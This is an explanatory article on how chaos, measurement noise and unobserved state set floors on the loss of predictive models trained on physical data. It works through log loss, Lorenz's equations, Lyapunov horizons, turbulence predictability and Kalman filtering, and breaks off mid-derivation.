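# How chaos, measurement noise and unobserved state limit prediction from physical data

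## What irreducible loss is

A predictive model takes inputs, such as the past hour of readings from a weather station, and forecasts something it has not yet received, such as the next reading. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which measures how badly the forecasts fit the outcomes. Language models train on text that people wrote, and people often argue that the writers' abilities limit what such a model can become. Video, sensor logs and scientific measurements have no writer, and a model trained on them could pick up regularities that no person has noticed. This raises the question of what limits how well it can predict.

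Irreducible loss, also called the floor, is the average loss that the best possible predictor would still have, given a stated set of inputs and a stated target. It would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. Any loss a model has beyond the floor is reducible, and may arise because the model is too small or its training too short. In physical data, the floor has three main sources: chaos, which makes tiny differences between two states of a system grow quickly; noise in the instruments; and the large part of the world that nobody measures.

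### Log loss and its two parts

Models that output probabilities usually train on log loss. If a model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, its loss on that case is log(1/q). The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave the outcome probability 1/2, and 3 bits if it gave 1/8. Log loss also measures compression. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that an outcome with probability p takes roughly log(1/p) bits to encode, so a model's total loss on a file is close to the size of the file when compressed using that model.

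Suppose that, for some fixed input, outcome y occurs with true probability p(y) and the model gives it probability q(y). The average loss is the sum of p(y) log(1/q(y)) over all outcomes. Multiplying and dividing by p(y) inside the logarithm splits this sum in two:

Σ p(y) log(1/q(y)) = Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The term Σ p(y) log(1/p(y)) is the entropy of the outcome. It contains only the true probabilities, so no change to the model can alter it. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between truth and model, and it is never negative. To see why, note that ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z. Hence Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which cannot exceed zero because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1. Reversing the sign gives the result. The divergence is zero only when q equals p. Averaging over all inputs X then gives, for a target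 Y:

average log loss = H(Y|X) + average KL divergence

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is the lowest expected log loss a predictor can achieve from X, and a predictor achieves it by forecasting the true conditional distribution (Xu and Raginsky, 2020, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*).

For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1), or 0.469 bits per flip.

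| Probability the model gives to heads | Average loss (bits per flip) | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.80 | 0.522 | 0.053 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.208 |

Raising the forecast probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the forecast look more informative but increases its average loss, because an occasional tails then has a loss of 6.6 bits. A model can also learn the coin's bias from the flips. Laplace's rule gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. After 9 heads in 10 flips, the forecast is 0.833 and the excess loss is 0.026 bits. After 90 heads in 100 flips, the excess is 0.0005 bits. More flips push the excess towards zero but don't reduce the 0.469 bits of irreducible loss.

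*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) makes the same point with an "omniscient" predictor, whose average loss is still the conditional entropy even though it knows the process behind the data and the whole history so far. The paper bounds the loss above that level by the sum of an estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, and a misspecification error, which shrinks as the model grows. The same limit applies to compression. Claude Shannon showed that no code from which the original can be uniquely recovered has an average length below the entropy, and Goldberg and colleagues note that coding with a wrong distribution adds the KL divergence to the average length, apart from rounding.

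For a long sequence, such as a sensor log, the lowest achievable average loss per step is the entropy rate, which is the average new information in each step given all of the past. The Lempel–Ziv algorithms, a family of general-purpose compressors, approach this rate without knowing the source in advance, provided the source's statistics are stable over time and can be estimated from a single long sample.

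Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs or weather, so researchers estimate irreducible loss indirectly. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted loss curves with a constant, which they called the irreducible loss, plus a term that shrinks as scale increases. Interpreting that constant as the distribution's entropy assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly.

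### The floor for squared error

Many physical forecasts are single numbers, scored by the square of the error. Let m(X) be the average of the target Y over all cases with the same input X, and let f(X) be the forecast. The error Y − f(X) is then the sum of Y − m(X) and m(X) − f(X). Squaring produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because Y − m(X) averages to zero for each input. What remains is:

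average squared error = average variance of Y given X + average of (m(X) − f(X))²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f(X) = m(X). The irreducible loss is therefore the variance of the target given the inputs.

A storeroom's temperature is constant within a day but varies between days, with a standard deviation of 2 °C around a known mean. A thermometer adds an independent random error to each reading, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the daily temperatures and the errors are both normally distributed, the lowest achievable losses are as follows.

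| Target | Inputs | Floor (°C²) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's true temperature | Long-run mean only | 4.00 |
| Today's true temperature | One reading | 0.24 |
| Today's true temperature | Two readings | 0.12 |
| Next reading today | One reading | 0.49 |
| Next reading today | Today's true temperature | 0.25 |

The value for one reading is the inverse of the summed precisions (one over the variance) of the two sources of information: 1/(1/4 + 1/0.25) = 0.235. A forecast of the next reading is also subject to that reading's own error, which adds 0.25, so even someone who knew the true temperature exactly would miss the next reading by about half a degree.

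The best forecast under squared error can differ from the best forecast under log loss. If a ball will roll one metre left or one metre right with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the midpoint, where the ball never ends up. The best forecast under log loss gives each side probability 1/2.

### Irreducible given what

The table lists five loss floors for the storeroom, and there could be more, so "the irreducible loss of temperature" has no meaning until someone states the inputs and the target. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make this point about the distinction between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which is due to chance, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. In their example, two classes of objects overlap when a learner sees only one feature, so some cases look random. Adding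 a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the apparent randomness. They conclude that the distinction depends on the setting of the problem.

Added inputs can lower the best achievable loss or leave it unchanged, and they can never raise it. The reason is simple: a predictor with an extra input Z can always ignore it. For log loss the improvement is H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), the information that Z carries about Y beyond what X already provides. For squared error it is the amount by which Z shifts the best forecast, squared and averaged. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020)

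 gives the matching result for losses in general: as *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* puts it, the minimum achievable expected loss is a generalized conditional entropy, and it falls as a learner receives more data.

The rule holds only on average and only for the best predictor. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, gives an example in which a few features of a property put the chance of a sale near zero. Learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance towards one half. This makes the outcome less predictable, since a 1% chance has an entropy of 0.08 bits and an even chance has an entropy of 1 bit. Other cases must become more predictable by enough to make up for it. A trained model can also do worse with more inputs because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs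 more data.

Adding training examples, like adding inputs, does not always help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two settings. Every training example comes from setting 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In setting 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, fixed beforehand. However many training examples a model sees, it still has one bit of uncertainty about the label in setting 1, but a single observation from that setting removes it. A predictor that knew the process would have zero loss in setting 1, and more data from setting 0 brings a model no closer to that floor. In a noisy version where a small share of the examples comes from setting 1, the number of examples needed scales inversely with that share. A model trained on a long archive of physical data has much the same problem with any condition the instruments never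 sampled.

The floor also depends on the units when the target is continuous. Log loss then uses probability densities, so the floor can be negative, and a loss near zero doesn't show that a model is near its floor. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C has an entropy of 1.05 bits, and one with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C has an entropy of −0.27 bits. Switching to Fahrenheit adds 0.85 bits to both.

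### The ideal learner

The coin example assumed that the learner knew the data came from a coin. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that assumes almost nothing about the source of its data. It treats every computable process as a hypothesis and predicts with a weighted mixture of them. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a process ν the starting weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Simpler processes start with more weight, and the data then shift weight towards the processes that predicted them well.

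The mixture's loss has a bound that takes only a few steps to derive. Call the true process μ and the mixture ξ. Since ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is the true process times its weight, every sequence x satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2. The left side is the mixture's log loss on the whole sequence minus the loss of a predictor that knew μ from the start. Goldberg and colleagues split this difference into steps. Both probabilities are products of one-step predictions, so the logarithm becomes a sum, and the average of each term is the KL divergence at that step. The total expected excess loss over a sequence of any length is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2 nats, or K(μ) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress that such bounds depend only on the true process's initial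 weight.

If the shortest program for the 90% coin takes 500 bits, the ideal predictor's expected loss over a million flips is at most 500 bits above the coin's total entropy of about 469,000 bits. Not knowing the coin's bias in advance therefore adds at most 0.0005 bits per flip to the 0.469 bits due to randomness. Laplace's rule, which treats the bias as an unknown number between 0 and 1, has an excess loss of about 10 bits over the same million flips, and this excess grows with the logarithm of the number of flips. A deterministic process has zero entropy, so the ideal predictor's total loss stays finite however long the sequence runs.

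The bound assumes that the true process is computable. Hutter considers this a mild assumption, since a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer can imitate any mechanical process). A more serious limitation is that no computer can run the predictor exactly, because no program can compute K in general. The result is still directly relevant to models without a human author to imitate, because the bound depends only on the length of the process's program and the entropy of its output, not on the skill of whoever or whatever produced the data.

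### Three floors

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power but only the data it receives. Varying these two conditions separates three floors that people often run together.

| Floor | What the predictor has | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect-knowledge floor | The exact present state and unlimited computation | Nothing, for a fixed target |
| Sensor floor | The available measurements and unlimited computation | More or better instruments |
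| Computation floor | The available measurements and limited computation | Faster hardware or better algorithms |

Each floor is at least as high as the one above it in the table. Measurements contain no information about the future that the full state lacks, so replacing the state with measurements cannot lower the floor. Limiting computation rules out some predictors, and the best remaining predictor cannot have a lower loss than the best predictor overall.

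In the storeroom, the perfect-knowledge floor for the next reading is 0.25 °C², and the sensor floor with one earlier reading is 0.49 °C². The gap between these floors can be far wider in a chaotic deterministic system. Because the system is deterministic, its perfect-knowledge floor is zero squared error however far ahead we predict, but a small error in measuring its present state can ruin the forecast.

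A limit on computing power can by itself greatly raise the lowest loss a predictor can reach. A pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces random-looking digits, might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's entropy is 256 bits, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a secure generator looks almost entirely random to any predictor with a realistic time limit, so the loss is close to a million bits. They call this apparent randomness time-bounded entropy and name chaotic systems as another source of it.

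### A floor on loss and a ceiling on capability

A floor limits how well anyone can forecast one target from one set of inputs, but it does not by itself limit what a model learns while training to make those forecasts, or what someone can do with them. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images pixel by pixel and then retrained them to name the object in a picture. Accuracy at naming objects kept improving with model size even after the image-generation loss had levelled off near its estimated floor.

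A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and the estimated floor was about 2.2 nats for each, or some 6,800 nats per image. Identifying which of a thousand kinds of object the image shows takes at most 6.9 nats, about a thousandth of that. A model can therefore learn a great deal about what a picture shows while its total loss barely changes, because most of the loss comes from unneeded fine detail. A large drop in loss may also reflect only better modelling of texture.

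A predictor's loss does not by itself determine how good the decisions based on its predictions will be. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a medical test that puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, where missing a cancer is a hundred times as bad as needless treatment or further testing. Acting as if the patient has cancer is then the better choice, although nine in ten such patients are healthy. No predictor with only that test result can tell which patients are ill, but a doctor who uses the probability well will do much better than one who acts on the most likely outcome. The doctor can also order a second test, and the irreducible loss given both results is, on average, no higher than with the first result alone.

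## Theory: how chaos turns small errors into lost predictability

A forecast starts from an estimate of the system's present state, called the initial condition, and chaos makes the error in that estimate grow. In some systems a better estimate always extends the forecast a little, but in others further improvements eventually stop extending it.

### Two paths that start together

The standard example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the flow of a fluid layer heated from below to three equations:

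dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is proportional to the strength of the circulation and Y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, where r represents the strength of the heating. Steady circulation becomes unstable once r exceeds 24.74, so at 28 the fluid never settles. The computed path circles one of two steady states in widening loops, crosses over to circle the other, and keeps switching at irregular intervals.

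If a second path starts a millionth of a unit away from the first, the gap between them grows exponentially, as Boffetta, Lacorata and Vulpiani found when they plotted it in *Introduction to Chaos and Diffusion*. The growth rate is about 0.9 per time unit, so on average the gap is 0.00009 after 5 time units, 0.008 after 10 and 0.7 after 15. After about 19 time units, it reaches about 20, the typical distance between two states picked at random from the system's long-run behaviour. The gap then stops growing, and the first path no longer helps to locate the second.

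Lorenz proved that a path that stays within a bounded region must be unstable in this way if it never settles into nearly repeating itself. Because the region is bounded, the path will at some point pass extremely close to a state it visited long before. If neighbouring paths stayed together, it would then follow its own earlier course and go on nearly repeating itself.

Lorenz also found a simple rule in the output. Z reaches a peak on each loop, and the height of one peak almost exactly fixes the height of the next. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and slightly idealised, the rule is:

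next M = 2M if M is below 1/2, and 2 − 2M if M is above 1/2

Any error in M doubles at each step until it is too large to ignore. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 become 0.400 and 0.528 after seven steps. These lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so in the full equations one path switches to the other steady state while the second path stays where it is.

As Lorenz pointed out, an investigator who did not know the equations could find this rule in the data and use it to forecast. A model trained on measurements can likewise learn the rule completely, but it still lacks the digits of the starting value that nobody measured.

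### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent λ makes the rate of separation precise. If δ(t) is the distance between two paths at time t, then

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ(0)→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0))

The initial distance has to shrink towards zero before time goes to infinity, so that the gap never becomes as large as the system itself. A positive λ means chaos.

A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables, and their sum is the rate at which a small volume of states expands or contracts. In the Lorenz equations, every volume shrinks at the constant rate σ + b + 1, or 13.7 per time unit, and the three exponents are roughly 0.9, 0 and −14.6. A small cloud of possible states therefore stretches in one direction and flattens much faster in another. It also folds over, which lets paths keep separating without leaving a bounded region.

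The forecast horizon follows in one step. Suppose the initial condition has error δ and the user can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is good enough until δe^(λT) = Δ, so

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

With λ = 0.9 and a tolerated error of 1, the horizons are as follows.

| Initial error | Horizon (time units) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 7.7 |
| 0.000001 | 15.4 |
| 0.000000001 | 23.0 |

Making the initial measurement 1,000 times more accurate extends the forecast by ln(1000)/0.9, or about 7.7 time units. The peaks in Lorenz's printed results are about 0.75 time units apart once the switching begins, so this is about ten more loops. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 7.7 units. The natural unit for measuring forecast length is the Lyapunov time, 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Here λ is about 0.9, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 time units. No plausible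 instrument would allow a forecast longer than a few dozen Lyapunov times.

The formula assumes exact equations, but an imperfect model adds a little new error at every step. It uses an average growth rate, although the actual rate depends on the system's state. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) follows a small ring of starting states in the Lorenz equations. From one location the ring does not grow at all, but from another, almost midway between the two steady states, it soon spreads too widely for a useful forecast. The formula also holds only while errors are very small, which is a severe restriction in fluids.

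### Bits from a deterministic system

A deterministic system can have a positive entropy rate, as the doubling rule shows. Suppose an observer records only whether each M is above or below 1/2. For almost every starting value, the record has the statistics of fair coin flips. The best forecast of the next entry from all the earlier ones therefore has a loss of 1 bit, although someone who knew the starting value exactly would have no loss.

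Each entry in the record halves the range of starting values that could have produced it, which gives the observer one more binary digit of the true value. That value has infinitely many digits. Unlimited computing power would recover a pseudorandom generator's seed, but it cannot recover digits of a physical state that no instrument has recorded.

Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy extends this idea to any dynamical system. Divide the possible states into cells and note which cell the system occupies at each step. A run of n cells is a word, and the entropy of the words of length n is

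H(n) = Σ P(word) ln(1/P(word))

The difference H(n + 1) − H(n) is the average information in the next symbol when the previous n are known. As n grows, it approaches the entropy rate for that choice of cells. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy h is the largest entropy rate that any choice of cells can give. The minimum average uncertainty of a prediction based only on past cells can therefore be as high as h per step, but no higher.

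If the Lyapunov exponents are known, h can be found without counting words, because Pesin's identity equates it with the sum of the positive exponents. Only these count because stretching reveals new digits and contraction does not. If a small range of states doubles in length, the observer needs one more bit to say which part of it the system is in. Lorenz's equations have one positive exponent, so h is 0.9 nats, or about 1.3 bits, per time unit. At 0.75 time units per loop, that is almost exactly one bit per loop, as expected from the doubling rule.

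Gilpin (2023), in *Generative learning for nonlinear dynamics*, and Boffetta and colleagues state the identity as an equality, while Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, state it only as an upper bound. The bound holds very generally for smooth systems. Equality also requires the system's long-run distribution of states to spread smoothly along the stretching directions. It fails, for example, when a sequence under the doubling rule starts at exactly 2/3. The sequence stays at 2/3 forever, so it is perfectly predictable and has zero entropy, yet any error in it would double at each step. Typical paths of the Lorenz system do meet the condition for equality.

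The horizon formula and the entropy describe the same loss of predictability. A measurement 1,000 times finer supplies about 10 more bits along the stretching direction. These bits are lost at 1.3 per time unit, so they last 7.7 time units. Keeping a forecast at constant precision requires new measurements that supply information at the same rate. A predictor with a long, noise-free and finely resolved record, sampled ten times per time unit, would have a minimum uncertainty of about 0.13 bits per reading.

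### Chaos, noise and the resolution of the instrument

Noise also limits prediction, but entropy depends on measurement resolution differently for noise than for chaos. In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues use ε-entropy, which Gaspard and Wang had earlier worked out for many kinds of process. The definition is the same as before except that the cells have a fixed width ε, so ε-entropy is the new information per unit time from an instrument of that resolution.

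| Source of the data | ε-entropy as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
| Regular motion, such as a clock's | Zero, given a long enough record |
| Chaos | Levels off at the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |
| Independent noise, read at fixed intervals | Gains one bit per reading with every halving of ε |
| Brownian motion, read often enough | Quadruples with every halving of ε |

Suppose a thermometer's readings contain random error, and each is recorded to one more decimal digit. The new digit is pure noise, so predicting it takes another 3.3 bits of information per reading. Adding a digit to noise-free readings of the Lorenz system also makes the first reading harder to predict, but it makes past readings more precise too, so the information needed for prediction stays near 1.3 bits per time unit in the long run. Noise has infinite entropy in the limit of perfect resolution, but *Role of chaos for the validity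 of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) explains that its entropy is finite at any fixed resolution. A finite entropy alone therefore does not show whether the readings come from chaos or noise.

Checking whether a plot of entropy against resolution levels off can in principle distinguish chaos from noise, but Cencini and colleagues show that this test easily fails. They compare two rules for a moving point. The first is chaotic and has no noise. The second adds a small random kick of size σ at every step to a rule that would not be chaotic on its own, because its graph consists of many short segments too shallow to stretch errors. At resolutions coarser than σ, the two are practically indistinguishable. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* compares a chaotic rule of slope 2.4 with a noisy rule that has 10,000 segments of slope 0.9 and kicks of 0.0001,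 so only an instrument that resolved differences below 0.0001 would separate them.

The amount of data is as much of an obstacle as the resolution. To recognise a deterministic system from a record, an analyst needs many occasions on which it came back close to an earlier state. If the analyst wants to see deterministic behaviour over a range of scales R (the coarsest usable scale divided by the finest), the number of readings N must satisfy

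N ≥ R^D e^(mτh)

Here D is the dimension of the set of states the system visits, m is the number of successive readings compared at a time, and τ is the interval between them. For a tenfold range of scales, the first factor is 100 when D is 2 and ten billion when D is 10. The second factor raises these figures, since m must exceed D.

Gaspard and colleagues recorded about 150,000 positions of a particle jittering in a liquid, measured an ε-entropy that grew as 1/ε², and took this as evidence of chaos among the molecules. Cencini and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes the system is deterministic. True randomness gives the same curve, and so does a sum of many regular oscillations, which is not chaotic. Another group estimated that telling molecular chaos apart from one non-chaotic alternative, a particle bouncing among fixed square obstacles, would take at least 10^34 data points.

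Cencini and colleagues suggest calling a signal deterministic or random over a stated range of scales, rather than asking what the system "really" is. This is sensible when estimating irreducible loss, because a plateau in a model's loss doesn't by itself show whether better instruments would help. They would help if the plateau comes from chaos in a system with few variables, but if the system itself receives random kicks, measuring its state more finely than the size of the kicks hardly improves predictions.

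### When better measurements stop helping

In Lorenz's 1963 equations, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. But in 1969 Lorenz argued that in some fluids, two slightly different states become as different as two random states within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. This limit is intrinsic because it would remain even with a near-perfect model and near-perfect measurements. The practical limit, with existing models and instruments, can only be shorter.

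The argument concerns turbulent flow, where large eddies contain smaller ones, which contain still smaller ones. An error confined to the smallest eddies first spoils the forecast of eddies twice their size, then of eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the largest. Each stage takes about as long as an eddy of that size takes to turn over. Small eddies turn over quickly, so the error soon passes through them.

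The turnover time depends on how the flow's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Physicists describe this by a spectrum E(k), where the wavenumber k is large for small eddies. Eddies at wavenumber k have a size of about 1/k and a speed of about √(kE(k)). Dividing size by speed gives the turnover time:

τ(k) ≈ k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

If the spectrum is a power law, E(k) = Ak^(−p), then τ(k) is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives this form for Lorenz's theory. Halving the eddy size doubles k, which multiplies τ by 2^((p−3)/2). In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, p is 5/3, so the factor is 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

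Suppose a forecaster starts out knowing all eddies down to some size perfectly and nothing about smaller ones. The horizon for the largest eddies is then the sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, with one term for each size the error must pass through.

| Smallest eddies known, relative to the largest | Horizon (turnover times of the largest eddies) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.63 |
| 1/4 | 2.03 |
| 1/16 | 2.43 |
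| 1/512 | 2.68 |
| No lower limit | 2.70 |

The sum can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7. Going from 1/16 to 1/512 means observing eddies 32 times smaller, but it extends the forecast by only a tenth. Palmer uses a simpler factor of one half, for which endlessly refining the computer grid would only double the original horizon. The figure of 2.7 is approximate because the method gives each stage's duration only up to a constant, but the sum is finite whatever the constant is.

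Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, reach the same result through the size of the error. They use a finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), which is the growth rate of errors of size δ. It comes from timing how long an error takes to grow by a fixed factor and averaging over many trials. Where turbulence follows the 5/3 spectrum, λ(δ) is roughly F/δ², with δ as an error in velocity and F as the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. Small errors therefore grow much faster, in proportion to their size, than large ones. Since dδ/dt = δλ(δ) = F/δ, the time for an error to grow from δ to Δ is

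T = (Δ² − δ²)/(2F)

Unlike in the logarithmic formula, reducing the initial error soon stops extending the horizon by much. An initial error one tenth of the tolerated error already gives 99% of the longest possible horizon, so making the initial error a further 1,000 times smaller adds at most the remaining 1%.

In this idealised equation, an error of exactly zero can also start to grow. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows how a deterministic equation can allow this, using the textbook example dx/dt = √|x| with x starting at 0. One solution stays at 0 for ever, and another leaves along x = t²/4. Both are possible because a unique solution is guaranteed only when the equation is smooth enough, and √|x| has infinite slope at 0.

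Real fluids have viscosity, which smooths out motion below a certain size. For errors smaller than that, the exponential law and the horizon formula apply again, but Valadão and colleagues show that this doesn't make long forecasts possible in practice. The exponent for these small errors is about √Re divided by the turnover time of the largest eddies, where Re, the Reynolds number, compares a flow's speed and size with its viscosity. For a 10-metre-per-second wind and eddies a kilometre across, Re is about a billion. Extending a forecast by one turnover time would then require shrinking the initial error by a factor of e^31,600, a number with about 13,700 digits. Long before the initial error became that small, the random thermal motion of the air's molecules would be a larger source of error.

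Valadão and colleagues simulated this case with a simplified turbulence model that has one velocity variable for each size of eddy. They ran pairs of simulations from identical starting states but with different random thermal kicks, and the two simulations in each pair diverged. Once the differences had spread beyond the viscous range, they grew as they did in simulations without thermal noise, and at the same rate for both viscosities tested. They estimate that the effects of thermal noise reach the largest eddies in about one turnover time of those eddies.

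Lorenz's image of a butterfly in Brazil setting off a tornado in Texas is disputed. *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, argues that a real butterfly could not do this because friction between molecules would destroy so small a disturbance. Valadão and colleagues find that a disturbance below the viscous scale does shrink at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and can fall below the thermal noise. Without noise, it later grows. The critics may well be right about butterflies, but thermal noise is always present and is enough to make the prediction horizon finite.

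### Which flows have a finite horizon

Whether the sum of times converges depends on the exponent p.

| Energy spectrum | Factor per halving of size | Sum of all times (turnover times of the largest eddies) |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| k^(−7/3) | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| k^(−3) | 1 | No limit |
| k^(−4) | 1.41 | No limit |

The sum is finite when p is below 3, because small eddies then have enough energy to turn over faster than large ones. At p = 3 every stage takes equally long, so each halving of the smallest known eddy size adds the same amount to the prediction horizon, just as each halving of the initial error does in the 1963 equations.

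The borderline case, p = 3, is less certain than the table suggests. In *Atmospheric predictability*, Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) solved Lorenz's 1969 model for this case and found that the times still shrank by about 3% with each halving of size. In direct simulations of a two-dimensional flow with nearly the same spectrum, they shrank by about 15% per halving. Both results suggest a finite horizon, which contradicts Lorenz's extrapolation, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement.

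A more basic objection is that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of viscous flow restricted to a plane, provably have a unique solution that depends continuously on the starting state. An error at time T is at most L(T) times the initial error, for some finite L(T), so a small enough initial error allows prediction to any horizon, whatever the spectrum. Leung and colleagues accept the proof and examine the size of L(T). When p is below 3, L(T) grows exponentially as a model includes smaller eddies, and it stops growing only once the model resolves the viscous scale. Atmospheric models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse for that. Any forecast that anyone could make therefore has a finite horizon, even though the equations set no limit in principle.

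Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite horizon is a rigorous property of the equations for three-dimensional flow. The question is related to the Millennium Prize problem of whether those equations always have smooth solutions. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin judged that atmospheric simulations and operational forecasts support the limit for errors that are small compared with weather systems but still large compared with the viscous scale. They also found that the effect comes and goes in the real atmosphere, and that sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states can give warning of it.

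A known flaw in Lorenz's model is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum. Rotunno and Snyder addressed this in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* and, as Leung and colleagues report, found that predictability depends much more on the spectrum than on the choice of equation, so Lorenz's conclusion still holds. But the emphasis on tiny eddies may be misplaced. In *Atmospheric Predictability*, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that an initial error of a given absolute size reduces predictability by about the same amount in large eddies as in small ones. Large eddies hold far more energy, so a very small relative error in them reduces predictability as much as knowing nothing about the small ones. Better measurements of large-scale winds can therefore extend real forecasts, up to the intrinsic limit.

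### What stays predictable

Past the horizon, the best forecast is the system's invariant measure, the long-run distribution of the states it visits. For the doubling rule this distribution is uniform, so over a long run M spends a tenth of its time in any interval of length 0.1. A forecaster who knows the starting value to ten binary digits can say only that every value of M is equally likely a hundred steps later. The invariant measure therefore determines the value at which loss levels off at long lead times. Gilpin compares this distribution to the one a generative model learns, since an image model also samples from a distribution without reproducing any particular photograph.

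Averages over the invariant measure can satisfy exact relations. In the Lorenz equations, Z stays bounded, so the long-run average of dZ/dt is zero and the average of XY equals b times the average of Z. By the same reasoning, the average of X² equals the average of XY. The average of X is zero by symmetry, because reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged. The variance of X is therefore b times the average of Z. With b = 8/3 and an average Z of about 23.5 in simulations, the variance is about 63, which is the lowest mean squared error achievable when forecasting X far beyond the horizon. The minimum is much lower for forecasts of X's average over a long period, because the fluctuations largely cancel.

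Slow variables also stay predictable for longer than fast ones. The fastest process in a system usually sets the largest Lyapunov exponent, and the review *Predictability* notes that this exponent can be a poor guide to how predictable the large scales are. Collisions between air molecules amplify errors enormously within a fraction of a microsecond, yet the temperature of a closed storeroom an hour from now is easy to forecast. Errors in the molecules' positions quickly reach their maximum size, but even then they barely affect the temperature.

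The atmosphere lies between these cases because its fast and slow parts interact strongly. According to Leung and colleagues, the skill that remains after day-to-day forecasts fail comes mainly from averaging over time and from slowly varying parts of the climate. In *Living with the butterfly effect*, Buizza reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' monthly forecasts improved significantly after they began in 2004, particularly for large-scale, slowly changing events. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from the equations of two-dimensional flow without viscosity that interactions among a great many small motions can make the large-scale motion more predictable, the opposite of Lorenz's picture.

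## Sensor noise and unobserved state: theory and repeated measurements

The small errors that chaos amplifies usually come from the instruments. Even in systems without chaos, sensor noise raises the minimum prediction error, because it makes the forecaster's estimate of the present state less accurate and adds error to the later reading that the forecaster is trying to predict. Unmeasured variables also raise this minimum, although a long history of readings sometimes makes up for them.

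### Noise in the inputs and in the target

Suppose a quantity changes at each step by a random, normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance 1. A forecaster with perfect sensors knows its current value exactly, so the next reading is uncertain only because of the next step and has a variance of 1. A normal distribution with variance V has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeV), so the forecaster's average log loss can't be lower than 1.42 nats.

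Now give the sensor an independent, normally distributed error with variance R. The best forecast comes from the Kalman filter, a procedure that corrects a running estimate each time a reading arrives. Let P be the variance of the error in the filter's forecast of the next true position. When the reading comes in, the filter moves its estimate a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way towards it, which reduces the variance to (1 − K)P. The next random step then adds 1. After many readings, P settles at the value where the two changes cancel:

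P = (1 − K)P + 1

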